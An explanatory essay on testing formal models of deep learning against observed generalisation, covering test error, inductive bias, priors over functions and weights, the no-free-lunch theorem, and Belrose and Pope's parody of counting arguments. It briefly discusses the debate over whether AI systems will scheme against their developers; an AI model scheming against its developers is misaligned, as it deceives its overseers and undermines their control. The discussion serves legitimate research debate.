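# Testing formal models of deep learning against observed generalisation and overfitting

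## Generalisation, overfitting and what a formal model of training says

Deep learning gets a computer to do a task by giving it examples instead of rules. It uses a neural network, which is a long formula arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear step to the sums, such as turning negative values into zero. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the examples. Large networks have billions of weights.

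A network with that much freedom can match its examples in an enormous number of ways, most of which would give bad answers on new inputs, yet trained networks usually give good ones. Researchers have proposed several formal models that bear on this. A formal model, or formalism, is a mathematical account that turns a description of the network, the data and the training into claims about what the network learns or how well it performs.

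The claims that formal models make about training are unusually easy to check. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that the experimenter knows the network's layout, the data, the objective and the update rule exactly, and can record every weight at every step. The difficulty, in their view, is that these ingredients interact in complex ways. Checking a claim also requires knowing what kind of claim it is, and formal models of deep learning make several kinds.

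### Training error, test error and the gap

Suppose an engineer has 1,200 emails that people have already labelled as spam or not spam. She trains a network on 200 of them, the training set, and keeps the other 1,000 back as a test set. After training, the network mislabels 4 of the 200 training emails, so its training error is 2%. It mislabels 70 of the 1,000 test emails, so its test error is 7%. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error, here 5 percentage points. Generalisation itself means good performance on new examples from the same source, and the 7% is the number that measures it. The gap alone can mislead: a program that labels emails by tossing a coin has an error of about 50% on both sets and almost no gap. (Definitions vary a little. Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017), in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, keep the sign of the gap, while Zhao (2026), in *From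 Approximation to Emergence*, takes its absolute value.)

The test error is a decent estimate of the network's error on all the emails it might receive. For a test set of 1,000 emails, a standard inequality for averages of independent trials puts this true error within about 4.3 percentage points of the measured one, with 95% confidence. The same reasoning fails for the training error because, as Zhao explains, the inequality applies only to a function fixed before seeing the examples, and training uses the examples to choose the function. With enough functions to choose from, some will match 200 emails by luck.

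Suppose the engineer now trains a second network, with 50,000 weights, on the same 200 emails, and it gets all 200 right. This network interpolates, meaning that it fits every training example exactly. It is also overparameterised, meaning that it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit the training set. If its test error is 12%, it has overfitted, because it gets the last four training emails right but does worse on new ones. If its test error is 5%, it has interpolated without overfitting. Overfitting in this strict sense always harms performance on new data, but some authors use the word more loosely, for any fitting of noise in the training data, harmful or not. The survey *Deep learning* (2021) uses the phrase "benign overfitting", which relies on the looser sense, for accurate predictions from a model that has fitted its training data too closely.

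The usual training procedure is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. It starts from random weights, picks a training example at random, works out in which direction each weight would have to move to reduce the error on that example, and moves all the weights a small step that way. Then it picks another example. Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues (2023), in *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning*, write the step as

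w ← w − η ∇ℓ(w; x, y),

where ℓ is the loss, a smooth measure of error on the example with input x and correct output y, ∇ℓ is its slope with respect to the weights, and η is the step size. Take a "network" with one weight that computes wx, and the example x = 2, y = 6. With w = 1 the output is 2, the squared error is 16 and the slope is −16. A step size of 0.05 moves w to 1.8, which brings the output to 3.6 and the squared error down to 5.76. The direction from a single example is noisy, but averaged over the training set it equals the direction that reduces the total training error. In practice engineers use small batches of examples in place of single ones.

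### Why textbooks tied overfitting to the number of parameters

*Underfitting and Overfitting*, a university lecture by Bekkers, uses the classroom demonstration of overfitting, which involves no neural network. It fits polynomials of increasing degree to ten points from a sine curve, with a little random noise added to each. A constant and a straight line miss the shape, while a cubic follows the curve well. A polynomial of degree nine has ten coefficients, one for each point, so it can pass through all ten exactly. Its training error is then zero, but it swings wildly between the points, so its test error is very high. Its coefficients run to a million in size, and the large positive and negative terms cancel only at the training points.

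The same advice follows from classical theory in a more general form. Gerbelot and colleagues set out the standard result that the error of the function that best fits the training data exceeds that of the best function in the class by a term that grows like the square root of capacity divided by the number of examples. Capacity measures how many different labellings the class can fit, and for many classes it is roughly the number of parameters, so more parameters called for more data. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, quotes a well-known statistics textbook's statement that "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data".

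The demonstration is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion than people drew from it. The same degree-nine polynomial follows the sine curve closely when fitted to 100 points. Even with few points, many coefficients are harmful only if nothing guides the choice among the many sets of values that fit.

### Inductive bias

The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) both pass through the training points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), since the added term in g is zero at x = 0, 1 and 2. But at x = 3, f gives 3 and g gives 9. We can't tell from these points which function is right. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one function over another when both fit the training data.

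Every learning method needs a bias, and it succeeds only when that bias suits the data. Gerbelot and colleagues state the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that for any learning rule there is some source of data on which the rule barely beats guessing, even though a perfect predictor exists. With two possible labels, m training examples and N possible inputs, the expected error on that source is at least 1/2 − m/(2N). For 200 training emails out of a million possible ones, that is an expected error of at least 49.99%.

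A designer can build in a bias by forbidding some functions, for instance by allowing only straight lines. Wilson argues for allowing every function but penalising some more than others. He adds to the training loss a penalty on each coefficient of a polynomial that rises with the power of x it multiplies. If the penalty doubles with each power, f above has a penalty of 2 and g has a penalty of 62, so the method favours the line by a wide margin, though g stays available if it is needed to fit more data. Wilson then compared a quadratic, an ordinary polynomial of degree fifteen and a degree-fifteen polynomial with this kind of penalty on three problems of different complexity, with training sets of many sizes and 100 fits each. The penalised polynomial did as well as or better than the others throughout, even though it had as many coefficients as the ordinary one of the same degree.

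The training procedure can also introduce a bias that nobody deliberately added. Suppose a linear model has two weights and one training example, with input (1, 1) and target 2. Any weights that add up to 2 fit it. Gradient descent from (0, 0) moves both weights by equal amounts at every step, so it stops at (1, 1). A procedure that adjusts one weight at a time, until changing that weight no longer reduces the error, stops at (2, 0). Both solutions have zero training error, but on the new input (1, 0) the weights from gradient descent give 1 and the others give 2. Gerbelot and colleagues give the general rule that, for linear regression with more unknowns than equations, gradient descent from zero finds the solution whose weights have the smallest sum of squares, even though the procedure has no penalty term.

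### Functions, weights and programs

An inductive bias can be written as a prior, a probability distribution chosen before taking the training data into account. Formal models of deep learning differ in what they define this prior over.

Suppose there are a million possible emails and a function labels every one of them as spam. Strictly speaking, a function is an input-output table, so this function is one of 2^1,000,000 possible tables, and a uniform prior over tables gives it the same tiny probability as any table of random labels. But a single line of code can compute it, and a great many settings of a network's weights produce it.

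A very small network shows how much this matters. Let it have two weights, a and b, and compute f(x) = abx, and let each weight be −1, 0 or 1. There are nine weight settings but only three functions:

| Function computed | Weight settings that compute it | Probability if all settings are equally likely | Probability if all functions are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5/9 | 1/3 |
| x | 2 | 2/9 | 1/3 |
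| −x | 2 | 2/9 | 1/3 |

A uniform prior over weight settings favours the zero function, unlike a uniform prior over functions. With real-valued weights, infinitely many settings can give the same function. For example, multiplying the weight a by ten and dividing b by ten leaves the function unchanged. Zhao notes that the layers of real networks can be rescaled against each other in the same way, and that multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by a positive constant leaves every label unchanged.

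"Uniform over weights" is also an incomplete description without a statement of how the weights enter the formula. If w is uniform between 0 and 1 and a network computes w²x, half the probability falls on slopes below 1/4. If it computes wx instead, only a quarter does, although the two networks can compute exactly the same functions. Wilson makes the general point that a prior over weights induces a prior over functions, and that the induced prior controls generalisation. The parameter-function map, which assigns to each weight setting the function the network computes, converts the first prior into the second.

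There are infinitely many programs, so they cannot all have the same non-zero probability. The usual solution, which Wilson describes, is to make a program's probability fall exponentially with its length, so that each additional bit halves it. Here too, many programs compute the same function (a program can add a number and then subtract it again), but the shortest one contributes the most probability. The all-spam function, which has negligible probability under a uniform prior over tables, has a high probability under this prior because a short program can compute it.

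A claim such as "most solutions overfit" has no definite meaning until its author specifies the objects and the measure. For the same network and data, it can be true of tables but false of weight settings.

### Predictions and guarantees

The most detailed prediction a formal model can make is a probability distribution over the functions that training will produce. To derive one from a prior, a theorist typically discards every function that fails to fit the training set, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and claims that training returns functions with about those frequencies. This is a claim about the behaviour of SGD, so experiments can refute it. Suppose the distribution assigns a total probability of 1% to functions with a test error below 10%, but an experimenter trains the network twenty times from independent random starting weights and all twenty runs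 end below 10%. Under the model, the probability of that result is 1 in 10^40, so the model's prediction is false.

Other models predict only the test error. This prediction can be calculated by averaging over a distribution over functions, but a theorist can sometimes calculate it without knowing which functions training finds. The prediction is wrong if the measured error is higher or lower by more than chance allows. If the theory predicts 30% and the experiment gives 5%, the theory is wrong, even though the network did better than predicted. Simon and colleagues see the field moving towards this kind of work, with its emphasis on "accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds".

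A worst-case bound is an upper limit on the error that holds with some stated probability. Zhao gives a short derivation of one. Take a function whose true error is above ε. The chance that it gets n independent training examples all right is at most (1 − ε)^n, which is no more than e^(−εn). If the network can compute H different functions, the chance that *any* bad one passes is at most H times that. Set this to 5% and solve for ε: with 95% confidence, a network that makes no training mistakes has a true error of at most

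(ln H + ln 20) / n.

A network with 1,000 weights, each stored in 8 bits, can compute at most 2^8,000 functions, so 50,000 training examples guarantee an error below about 11%. With 100,000 weights, the limit on the error rises to about 1,100%.

No error rate can exceed 100%, so the larger network's error is certain to fall within its limit, and the limit rules nothing out. Theorists call such a bound vacuous. The network with the 1,100% limit could still have a test error of 3%. Theorems of this type show that small capacity implies a small gap, but they do not show that large capacity implies a large one, and Kawaguchi and colleagues trace much confusion to this point. A guarantee would be false only if the true error exceeded the limit more often than the stated 5% of the time, which would point to a mistake in the proof or to data that break its assumptions, such as new examples from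 a different source.

Guarantees can be non-vacuous even for large networks. Wilson cites an upper bound of 16.6% on the error, holding with at least 95% probability, for a network with millions of weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes on which guessing is wrong 90% of the time. A true error of 4% would satisfy this bound as well as one of 16%. A vacuous bound is consistent with any experimental result, but experiments contradict a distribution that puts nearly all its probability on functions no better than guessing, because trained networks do better than that.

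## A uniform count of functions predicts overfitting

Most functions that fit a training set give bad answers everywhere else. If training picked one of them at random, with equal probability, the result would almost certainly overfit. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) made this argument explicitly, as a parody of an argument that future AI systems will probably scheme against their developers. They wanted to show that the same form of reasoning leads to a conclusion everyone knows is false.

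The parody's premise is that a network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, while a network that overfits can do almost anything outside its training set. So there are "more" networks that overfit than networks that generalise, and other things equal, we should expect SGD to select one that overfits.

The premises are true if "more" refers to functions in the strict sense of input-output tables. The doubtful step is the last one, which infers a probability from a number of possibilities. A counting argument is an inference of this kind, from "more possible outcomes have this property" to "training will probably produce it".

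### The count for four-digit addition

Belrose and Pope's example is the addition of two whole numbers between 0 and 9,999. There are 10,000² = 100 million possible pairs, and the sum can be any of the 19,999 whole numbers from 0 to 19,998. A function assigns one of these answers to each pair, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible functions (a number with about 430 million digits), and exactly one of them is addition.

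A training set of 992 problems fixes 992 of the answers. Each of the N = 99,999,008 unseen pairs can still have any of the 19,999 possible answers, so 19,999^N functions fit the training set perfectly. A uniform prior over functions makes all of these equally likely.

Now take one unseen pair, say 1,234 and 5,678, whose sum is 6,912. If we require the answer 6,912 here, the other N − 1 unseen answers remain free, so 19,999^(N−1) of the fitting functions get this pair right. The probability of a correct answer is therefore

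19,999^(N−1) / 19,999^N = 1/19,999.

The probability does not depend on the training problems, because under this prior the answer to one problem gives no information about the answer to any other. The probability would be the same with ten training problems or 99 million, and the same if 1,234 + 5,679 were among them.

On average, then, a function drawn from this distribution gets about 5,000 of the 100 million unseen sums right, an accuracy of 0.005%. To bound its chance of getting at least half of them right, choose any particular half of the unseen pairs. The chance that the function gets every pair in that half right is (1/19,999)^(N/2). There are at most 2^N ways to choose the half, and a function that gets at least half of the pairs right must get every pair right in at least one of them. So the chance is at most

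2^N × (1/19,999)^(N/2) ≈ 10^(−185,000,000).

Belrose and Pope report that this proportion was so small that their software rounded it to zero, but a pocket calculator can compute the bound using logarithms. The prediction can also be checked with far fewer than 100 million test problems. For a test of 100 unseen sums, the same formula gives a chance of no more than about 10^(−185) of getting half of them right.

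### What the addition networks learned

The 992 training problems come from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), in which Caballero, Gupta and colleagues looked for a formula to describe how performance changes with the amount of data, computation or weights. Belrose and Pope cite the experiment as showing that networks "do generalize to the test set", contrary to the prediction of massive overfitting.

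For the addition task, Caballero and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on training sets of 144 to 1,008 problems. They averaged over more than 1,000 runs at each size. Their plots show test cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct output, averaged over the test data. A perfect score is zero. The network's vocabulary is the ten digits, so a uniform guess among them scores ln 10, or 2.30. If the network writes every sum with five digits, the first can only be 0 or 1, and a uniform guess among the possible sums scores 1.98 per digit.

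The data that Caballero and colleagues released with their code include these averages:

| Training problems | Mean test cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| 160 | 2.14 |
| 448 | 2.04 |
| 544 | 1.96 |
| 640 | 1.51 |
| 736 | 0.97 |
| 800 | 0.76 |
| 928 | 0.56 |

With fewer than about 500 training problems, the networks did no better on new sums than uniform guessing, as the counting argument predicts. They improved quickly with more problems, fastest between about 600 and 740. The released values stop at 928 problems, but the curve fitted to them gives about 0.52 at 992.

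A cross-entropy of 0.56 doesn't determine accuracy. A network that gives the correct digit a probability of 57% every time has this score, and it gets every sum right if it always outputs the most probable digit. Another network could have the same score but get only about one sum in ten right, if it gave high probabilities to four correct digits and spread the fifth evenly over all ten possibilities. So the essay overstates the result when it sets the experiment beside the chance of "greater than 50% test accuracy". The curve shows that the networks had learned a good deal about sums they hadn't seen, but not that they got most of them right.

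The experiment still refutes the uniform count. Cross-entropy can't be negative, so if even 30% of the runs with 928 problems had scored 1.98 or worse, the mean would have been at least 0.59. More than two thirds of the runs must therefore have beaten uniform guessing, and the uniform count makes any noticeable improvement on guessing extremely improbable.

The argument has a second gap, because it counts all functions but draws a conclusion about only those the network can compute. Belrose and Pope infer that SGD does nothing like sampling uniformly from the *representable* functions that fit the training data. They note that writing down one table takes about 179 megabytes. The layer sizes that Caballero and colleagues list imply roughly 200,000 weights, which take up less than one megabyte at 32 bits each. The network can therefore compute at most about 10^1,900,000 of the 10^430,000,000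 tables, and counting all the tables does not show what most of the tables the network can compute are like.

Belrose and Pope support this claim with an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks with an extra loss term that rewarded wrong answers on held-out data. These networks fitted the training set almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%, while networks trained with ordinary SGD reached 98.5%. The experiment shows that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail to generalise, though it doesn't show that most functions that fit are like this. Belrose and Pope also point out that a wider network can represent more functions, most of them bad, so under a uniform count it should generalise worse. They say that wider networks usually generalise better, and never worse, provided that engineers adjust the starting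 weights and the step size to the width.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The training data also make no difference to the result in the best-known theorem about the limits of learning, the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s. In the addition count, the correct function is fixed and the learned function is random. Wolpert's theorem instead takes any learning method and averages its performance over all possible targets (the functions that could be correct), weighting each equally.

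Suppose a spam filter has two emails left to label. There are four possible combinations of correct labels. Whatever the filter guesses, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in the last. On average it gets one right, as a coin toss would. This average stays the same however the filter uses the training emails, because under a uniform distribution over targets the training labels carry no information about the remaining ones.

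The theorem also has a worst-case form, which Hazan (2019) derives from the average error in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*. Averaged over all targets, any learner is wrong on half of the inputs it hasn't seen, so if at least half of all inputs are unseen, its average error is at least 1/4. At least one target must therefore give it an error of 1/4 or more. The bound of 1/2 − m/(2N) that Gerbelot and colleagues state for m training examples and N possible inputs follows in the same way, because the learner may be right on the m inputs it has seen but is wrong, on average, on half of the rest.

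The theorem implies that no learning method is better than any other only under the uniform average, though people sometimes read it more broadly. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, explain that for every source of data on which a classifier does well there is an inverse source on which it does badly, and that the two cancel only because the theorem treats all sources as equally likely. In the addition example, almost all of the targets in the average are patternless tables that can't be written down in much less than 179 megabytes, and nobody trains networks on tasks like that.

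Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes performance as depending on how well the learner is "aligned" with the actual distribution of targets. For a single unseen input, when only exact answers count, the relation is

P(correct) = Σ P(learner answers y) × P(correct answer is y),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y and both probabilities take the training data into account. If either distribution is uniform over the 19,999 possible sums, the result is 1/19,999 regardless of the other. If both put nearly all their probability on the same answer, the result is close to 1.

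The no-free-lunch theorem implies that a learner needs an inductive bias suited to its tasks, but it doesn't identify that bias or give any reason to expect that SGD lacks one. The theorem also can't support the counting argument for overfitting, because it assumes a uniform distribution over tasks, and the counting argument needs one over the functions that training could produce.

### The principle of indifference

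Belrose and Pope argue that people mistakenly expect training to produce all fitting functions with equal probability because they rely on the principle of indifference. This is the rule that we should give every possible outcome of a random process the same probability when we have no reason to favour some over others. According to Belrose and Pope, the rule seems to work for coins and dice only because people make dice to land on each face equally often, and would choose some other object if dice didn't.

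The rule also gives different answers depending on how we divide up the outcomes. A falling die can rotate to any orientation, and if every orientation were equally likely when it came to rest, we would often see dice balanced on a corner. If instead we divide the outcomes into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a probability of 50%.

The blog post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) works through Bertrand's paradox. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

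- If we choose the two endpoints uniformly on the circle, the probability is 1/3.
- If we choose a radius, then a point uniformly along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius, the probability is 1/2.
- If we choose the chord's midpoint uniformly inside the circle, the probability is 1/4.

Each method is uniform over something. The question has no answer until somebody says how the chord gets drawn.

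The same applies to the addition network. If every table is equally likely, the chance that the network gets at least half of the unseen sums right is at most about 10^(−185,000,000). If every number of correct answers, from none to all, is equally likely, the chance is about 50%. We have no grounds for preferring either assumption unless we know something about how training works, and then we should use that knowledge instead.

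Some philosophers try to save the principle of indifference by restricting it. Michael Huemer, for example, proposes applying it only to the more fundamental of two variables, the one that explains the other. A network's weights explain which function it computes, so Huemer's rule would forbid a uniform count of functions but might allow a uniform count of weights. Belrose and Pope discuss his proposal but don't accept the restricted principle.

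A commenter on the 2026 post objected that its reasoning would be an argument against using probabilities in any unfamiliar situation. The author replied with a narrower claim, that uniform counts are a poor source of priors and can make people overconfident. The author still gives such counts some weight as evidence, but less the further they are from how the systems are really trained. That seems reasonable, and the count in the addition example is very far from real training because it involves no network, weights or SGD.

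### Weights, algorithms and starting distributions

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who had read a draft of the essay, thought the published version had lost the main point. He argued that it should have counted weight settings instead of functions. Some functions are produced by far more weight settings than others, as the zero function was in the two-weight network. Turner also pointed to some evidence that a function's share of weight space approximates the probability that SGD finds it. If that is right, a uniform count over weights could predict good generalisation where a uniform count over functions predicts none. Belrose replied that indifference reasoning is inappropriate in general, not just when applied to functions.

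Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, said that the argument should count algorithms. He would not use a formalism for counting arguments if it predicted overfitting, so he argued that the failed prediction in Belrose and Pope's essay showed only that they had chosen an unsuitable prior. One way to count algorithms is to treat long strings of random bits as programs. As a commenter on the essay explains, a simple program specifies only a few of the bits and leaves the rest free, so many more strings contain it than contain a complex one. Addition has a short program, but a typical table of 100 million unrelated answers has no program much shorter than the table itself.

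Hubinger also objected that a count over functions isn't generally well defined. It is well defined for addition because, as Belrose pointed out, there are finitely many inputs and outputs, and so finitely many functions. The objection is stronger when inputs can be any real number, because there are then infinitely many functions and no obvious way to spread probability evenly over them.

Belrose also had doubts about the alternatives. Counting algorithms seems to require a fact about which algorithm a given network is running, and she doubted that there is one. Weights are well defined, but a claim such as "more weight settings overfit than generalise" is empirical and could easily be false. Hubinger said that he was happy to count over weights in principle, but that researchers don't understand the weight space well enough to do it effectively.

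The addition experiment can't settle this dispute, because all three of them reject the uniform count of functions and disagree about what should replace it. Belrose said the correct calculation weights each setting of the weights by the distribution from which the engineer draws the starting weights, rather than giving equal probability to equal volumes of weight space. The two methods can differ a lot. If an engineer draws a weight from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 95% of the draws fall between −0.2 and 0.2, whereas a uniform distribution between −1 and 1 puts only 20% of its probability there.

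On this view the calculation doesn't use the principle of indifference, because the engineer wrote the starting distribution into the training code and nobody has to assume it out of ignorance. Belrose would not call the result a counting argument, though she allowed that this might be a matter of terminology. A commenter on the essay makes a similar point with a lottery. We can infer from the number of losing tickets that a given ticket will probably lose, but only because every ticket has the same chance of winning. When the chances differ, the conclusion depends on them and can't be drawn from the number of possibilities alone.

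Predicting the trained network from the distribution of its starting weights requires a further assumption about training. The simplest is that SGD is about as likely to find a given function as we would be if we drew random starting weights until the network fit the training data. This could be false, but unlike a uniform count of functions, it is an assumption about a particular network and training procedure.

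## Whether a formal model must predict generalisation

In a 2024 comment on the essay, Hubinger objected that the uniform count of functions fails a very easy test. He wrote that predicting generalisation may be the most basic thing a good formalism for neural networks should get right. If a formalism predicts overfitting instead, his first response is to reject it.

This is an argument by modus tollens, the rule that if one claim implies another and the second is false, then the first is false too:

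1. If the formal model describes training correctly, trained networks do badly on new data.
2. Trained networks do well on new data.
3. So the formal model does not describe training correctly.

Belrose and Pope did not dispute this, since they had chosen the uniform count because it fails. But the argument doesn't quite establish Hubinger's requirement that a formal model must predict generalisation. It rules out models that predict overfitting, but not models that make no prediction about new data, such as a vacuous bound.

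Predicting generalisation is also not sufficient. A model on which every trained network has zero test error always predicts generalisation, but it is false, because networks can also fit random labels, and no method can predict random labels on new examples better than by guessing. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) therefore requires any theory to give the same explanation for both memorisation and generalisation.

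### Program priors and networks of fixed size

Belrose also criticised the formalisms that Hubinger had used in place of the uniform count. These included the universal prior, which is a count of random bit strings treated as programs, and the circuit prior, which favours functions that small circuits can compute. Belrose objected that SGD adjusts the numbers in one formula, whose structure, size and running time the engineer has already fixed, rather than searching through programs or circuits of different sizes. She concluded that these priors don't apply to neural networks, and that Hubinger should pay more attention to mainstream research on how real networks generalise.

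Hubinger replied that he had used the universal prior only because it is simple to reason about. He thought it captures some important facts about generalisation but is badly wrong about others. He also said that such a formalism is easy to restrict to algorithms of a fixed size, and Belrose asked him for an example.

Another commenter sketched how this could work by treating a network with one megabyte of memory as a one-megabyte computer file, which has 8 million bits. If a table of the training answers takes up half the file, the other 4 million bits can be anything, so 2^4,000,000 files contain the table. If a 1,000-byte program can compute the correct rule, it leaves 7,992,000 bits free, so 2^7,992,000 files contain the program. Far more one-megabyte files therefore contain the short program than the table.

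So a fixed size doesn't by itself rule out a preference for short programs. But weights differ from lines of code, and the sketch gives no reason to think that a network computing a simple function leaves most of its weights free to vary. As Belrose said, we have to study real networks to find out whether it does.

### Models with a narrower purpose

Much of the theory of neural networks isn't about generalisation. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) distinguishes generalisation from representation (which functions a network can compute) and optimisation (how training finds one that fits). A theorem about which functions a network can represent would remain true even if every trained network overfitted.

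Theories of the "edge of stability" are successful formal models of training, but how the curvature of the loss relates to generalisation is still an open question. Suppose the loss along some direction is λw²/2, where λ is the curvature. The slope is λw, so a gradient descent step with learning rate η moves w to (1 − ηλ)w. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and ends further away than it began. With η = 0.1 the limit is 20, and a curvature of 25 multiplies w by −1.5 at every step. Simon and colleagues describe experiments, with each step using the whole training set, in which the largest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value. Theories of this process closely match the path that the weights take.

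Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the success of overparameterised networks can't refute the classical theorems that give worst-case guarantees, because these networks don't meet the theorems' conditions. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), even loose guarantees help explain why networks often generalise better when they train on more data.

But a narrower purpose excuses a model from predicting generalisation only while people use it for that purpose. People also used classical theory to explain good generalisation, which they attributed to using a simple class of functions or giving up some fit in exchange for simplicity. An overparameterised network that interpolates does neither. Sterkenburg and colleagues show the problem this creates when the labels are noisy. Suppose label errors are so common that even the best possible predictor is wrong 10%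 of the time. A network that interpolates has zero training error and at least 10% test error, so the gap between them is at least 10 percentage points, however many examples it trains on. A guarantee that the gap shrinks to zero with more data can't hold for this network, yet its test error could be 11%, which is nearly as good as possible.

If a formal model fails to predict how well trained networks generalise, its theorems are still true, but its explanation of deep learning fails. *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (2019) listed the failure of worst-case theory to predict good generalisation among the puzzles of deep learning. There is even less reason to exempt a counting argument from this test, because its whole purpose is to predict what training will produce.

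### Assumptions about the data

The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no model can derive good generalisation from the network and the training procedure alone. For example, in the small network f(x) = abx from the first section, five of the nine weight settings compute the function 0, two compute x, and two compute −x. Suppose the only training example is x = 0 with the answer 0, which all nine settings fit. If the correct function is 0, a randomly chosen setting gives the right answer at x = 1 with probability 5/9. If the correct function is x, the probability is 2/9. The prior is the same in both cases, so when a prediction of this kind fails, the error may be in the prior or in the theorist's assumptions about the data.

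The uniform count of functions gives a probability of 1/3 whichever of the three functions is correct, just as it gave 1/19,999 for every unseen sum in the addition example. Because no assumption about the correct answers would change this prediction, its failure counts against the uniform count itself. With most other formal models, an experiment tests the model and the description of the data together.

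Some philosophers think the explanation lies in the description of the data. In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, Batterman and Woodward (2025) argue that generalisation is puzzling because classical theory lacks assumptions about the data. Real photographs come from very specific distributions, with correlations among more than two pixels at a time and statistics that follow power laws across scales. Batterman and Woodward argue that deep networks succeed on images because they are good at finding and using this structure.

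Simon and colleagues consider the objection that the field needs a theory of data instead of a theory of deep learning, and answer that it needs both. They note that some patterns recur in very different kinds of data. For example, many images and sounds have power-law spectra, and word frequencies follow a power law in many languages. This might partly explain why one training method works on so many tasks.

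People must be able to check the assumption about data separately. If a theorist defines "natural data" as whatever networks generalise on, the model can never fail. Sterkenburg and colleagues see a similar problem in the popular explanation that networks generalise because, among the functions that fit, they tend to learn simple ones. The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of functions, measured by its capacity, while the newer explanations call an individual function simple if it is smooth, has small weights or has a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem connecting these properties to good generalisation. They think the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like an ordinary application of Occam's razor.

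They discuss several ways to justify the assumption. The first is to claim that the world is simple, which they find too sweeping to explain much. Another is to say that data are simple because of how people select and organise them, though this fits text scraped from the internet less well than curated photographs. A third is to make the assumption only for particular kinds of task. They cite Teney and colleagues, who argue that the bias of common networks is close to ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. A formal model that predicts success on images and worse results on tables is less general but easier to test, because either prediction could be wrong.

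### Prediction and accommodation

Everyone who proposes a formal model today already knows that networks usually generalise, and can choose a model that gives this result. Philosophers of science distinguish accommodation, in which someone fits a theory to an observation, from prediction, in which the theory implies an observation that nobody used to build it.

Suppose a theorist has a prior with one adjustable number, which sets how strongly it favours smooth functions. She adjusts the number until the predicted test error for 1,000 training examples matches the measured error of 8%. This match is hardly any evidence for the prior, because she could probably have found such a value even if the prior had nothing to do with how networks learn. She then keeps the same value and predicts an error of 5% for 4,000 examples. The measured error is 5.2%. If a correct model would almost certainly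 come this close, but only one in twenty incorrect models would, this result multiplies the odds that the model is correct by about twenty.

A comment on Belrose and Pope's essay illustrates the risk. The commenter argued that a learning method generalises to the extent that it approximates a simplicity prior, and that larger networks generalise better, so they must approximate such a prior more closely. The conclusion may be true, but the commenter inferred it from the networks' good generalisation, so the same generalisation can't also serve as evidence for it.

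*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) warns against narrow explanations made to fit a single surprising result. It includes a parody called "A Unified Theory of Double Descent and Grokking Through Prime Network Parameters". In double descent, test error falls, rises and falls again as networks get larger. In grokking, a network suddenly improves on new data long after it has fitted the training data. The paper recommends using such surprises to refine or refute broader theories, for example by using double descent to revise the classical account of how error depends on model size.

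Known facts can still be evidence for a model, depending on how much freedom the theorist had to fit them. A model with no adjustable parts can gain support from them, and the distribution of a network's starting weights is a promising basis for such a model. Engineers commonly scale the starting weights by one over the square root of the network's width, which stops the signals inside it from exploding or dying away as it gets wider. A theorist who takes that distribution as given can't adjust it to produce generalisation. If the calculation gives the measured test error, that is better evidence than the same result from a prior picked to produce it.

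Requiring a model to accommodate known results can also rule it out. The uniform count has nothing to adjust, so it can't be made to agree with the addition experiment. A simplicity prior that does agree has passed a test that the uniform count failed, even if many other priors would also pass.

### What it was reasonable to expect beforehand

Joe Carlsmith, who wrote the report on scheming that Belrose and Pope criticised, defended a looser kind of counting. He agreed that it would have led people to give overfitting a substantial probability before they had any evidence, but he didn't think this unreasonable. In his view, someone who knew all the philosophical problems with the principle of indifference, but nothing about machine learning, should not have been very surprised to learn that SGD overfits.

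Carlsmith gave the example of Bob, who went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, a Chinese restaurant seems a good guess. Then we learn that last week Bob chose between 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and played golf. If we had guessed by counting the options, we would have wrongly picked a cinema, but Carlsmith doubted that this should change our guess about the restaurant much.

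One of the essay's authors replied that the looser argument still treats a roughly uniform distribution as a safe default, which was the assumption they had rejected. The author added that the more complex a process is, the more we should doubt that its results are uniformly distributed.

Carlsmith's point is a good defence of a person's uncertainty, but not of the formal model. Suppose somebody initially gives a 90% probability to the uniform count and 10% to the hypothesis that networks often learn the pattern, and a network then gets half of 100 new sums right. The chance of this result is at most about 10^(−185) under the uniform count. If it is 1/2 under the other hypothesis, the probability of the uniform count falls from 90% to less than 1 in 10^183. The initial guess may have been sensible, but keeping it after seeing the result would not be.

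The amount of evidence also matters. We learn little about Bob from a single round of golf. If he avoided the most common option on twenty outings in a row, with similar numbers each time, we would stop predicting his choices by counting options, because random choices would produce that record less than once in 10^20 tries. Researchers have seen networks generalise on far more than twenty tasks. Carlsmith himself said that counts matter much less once we have real evidence about SGD's biases.

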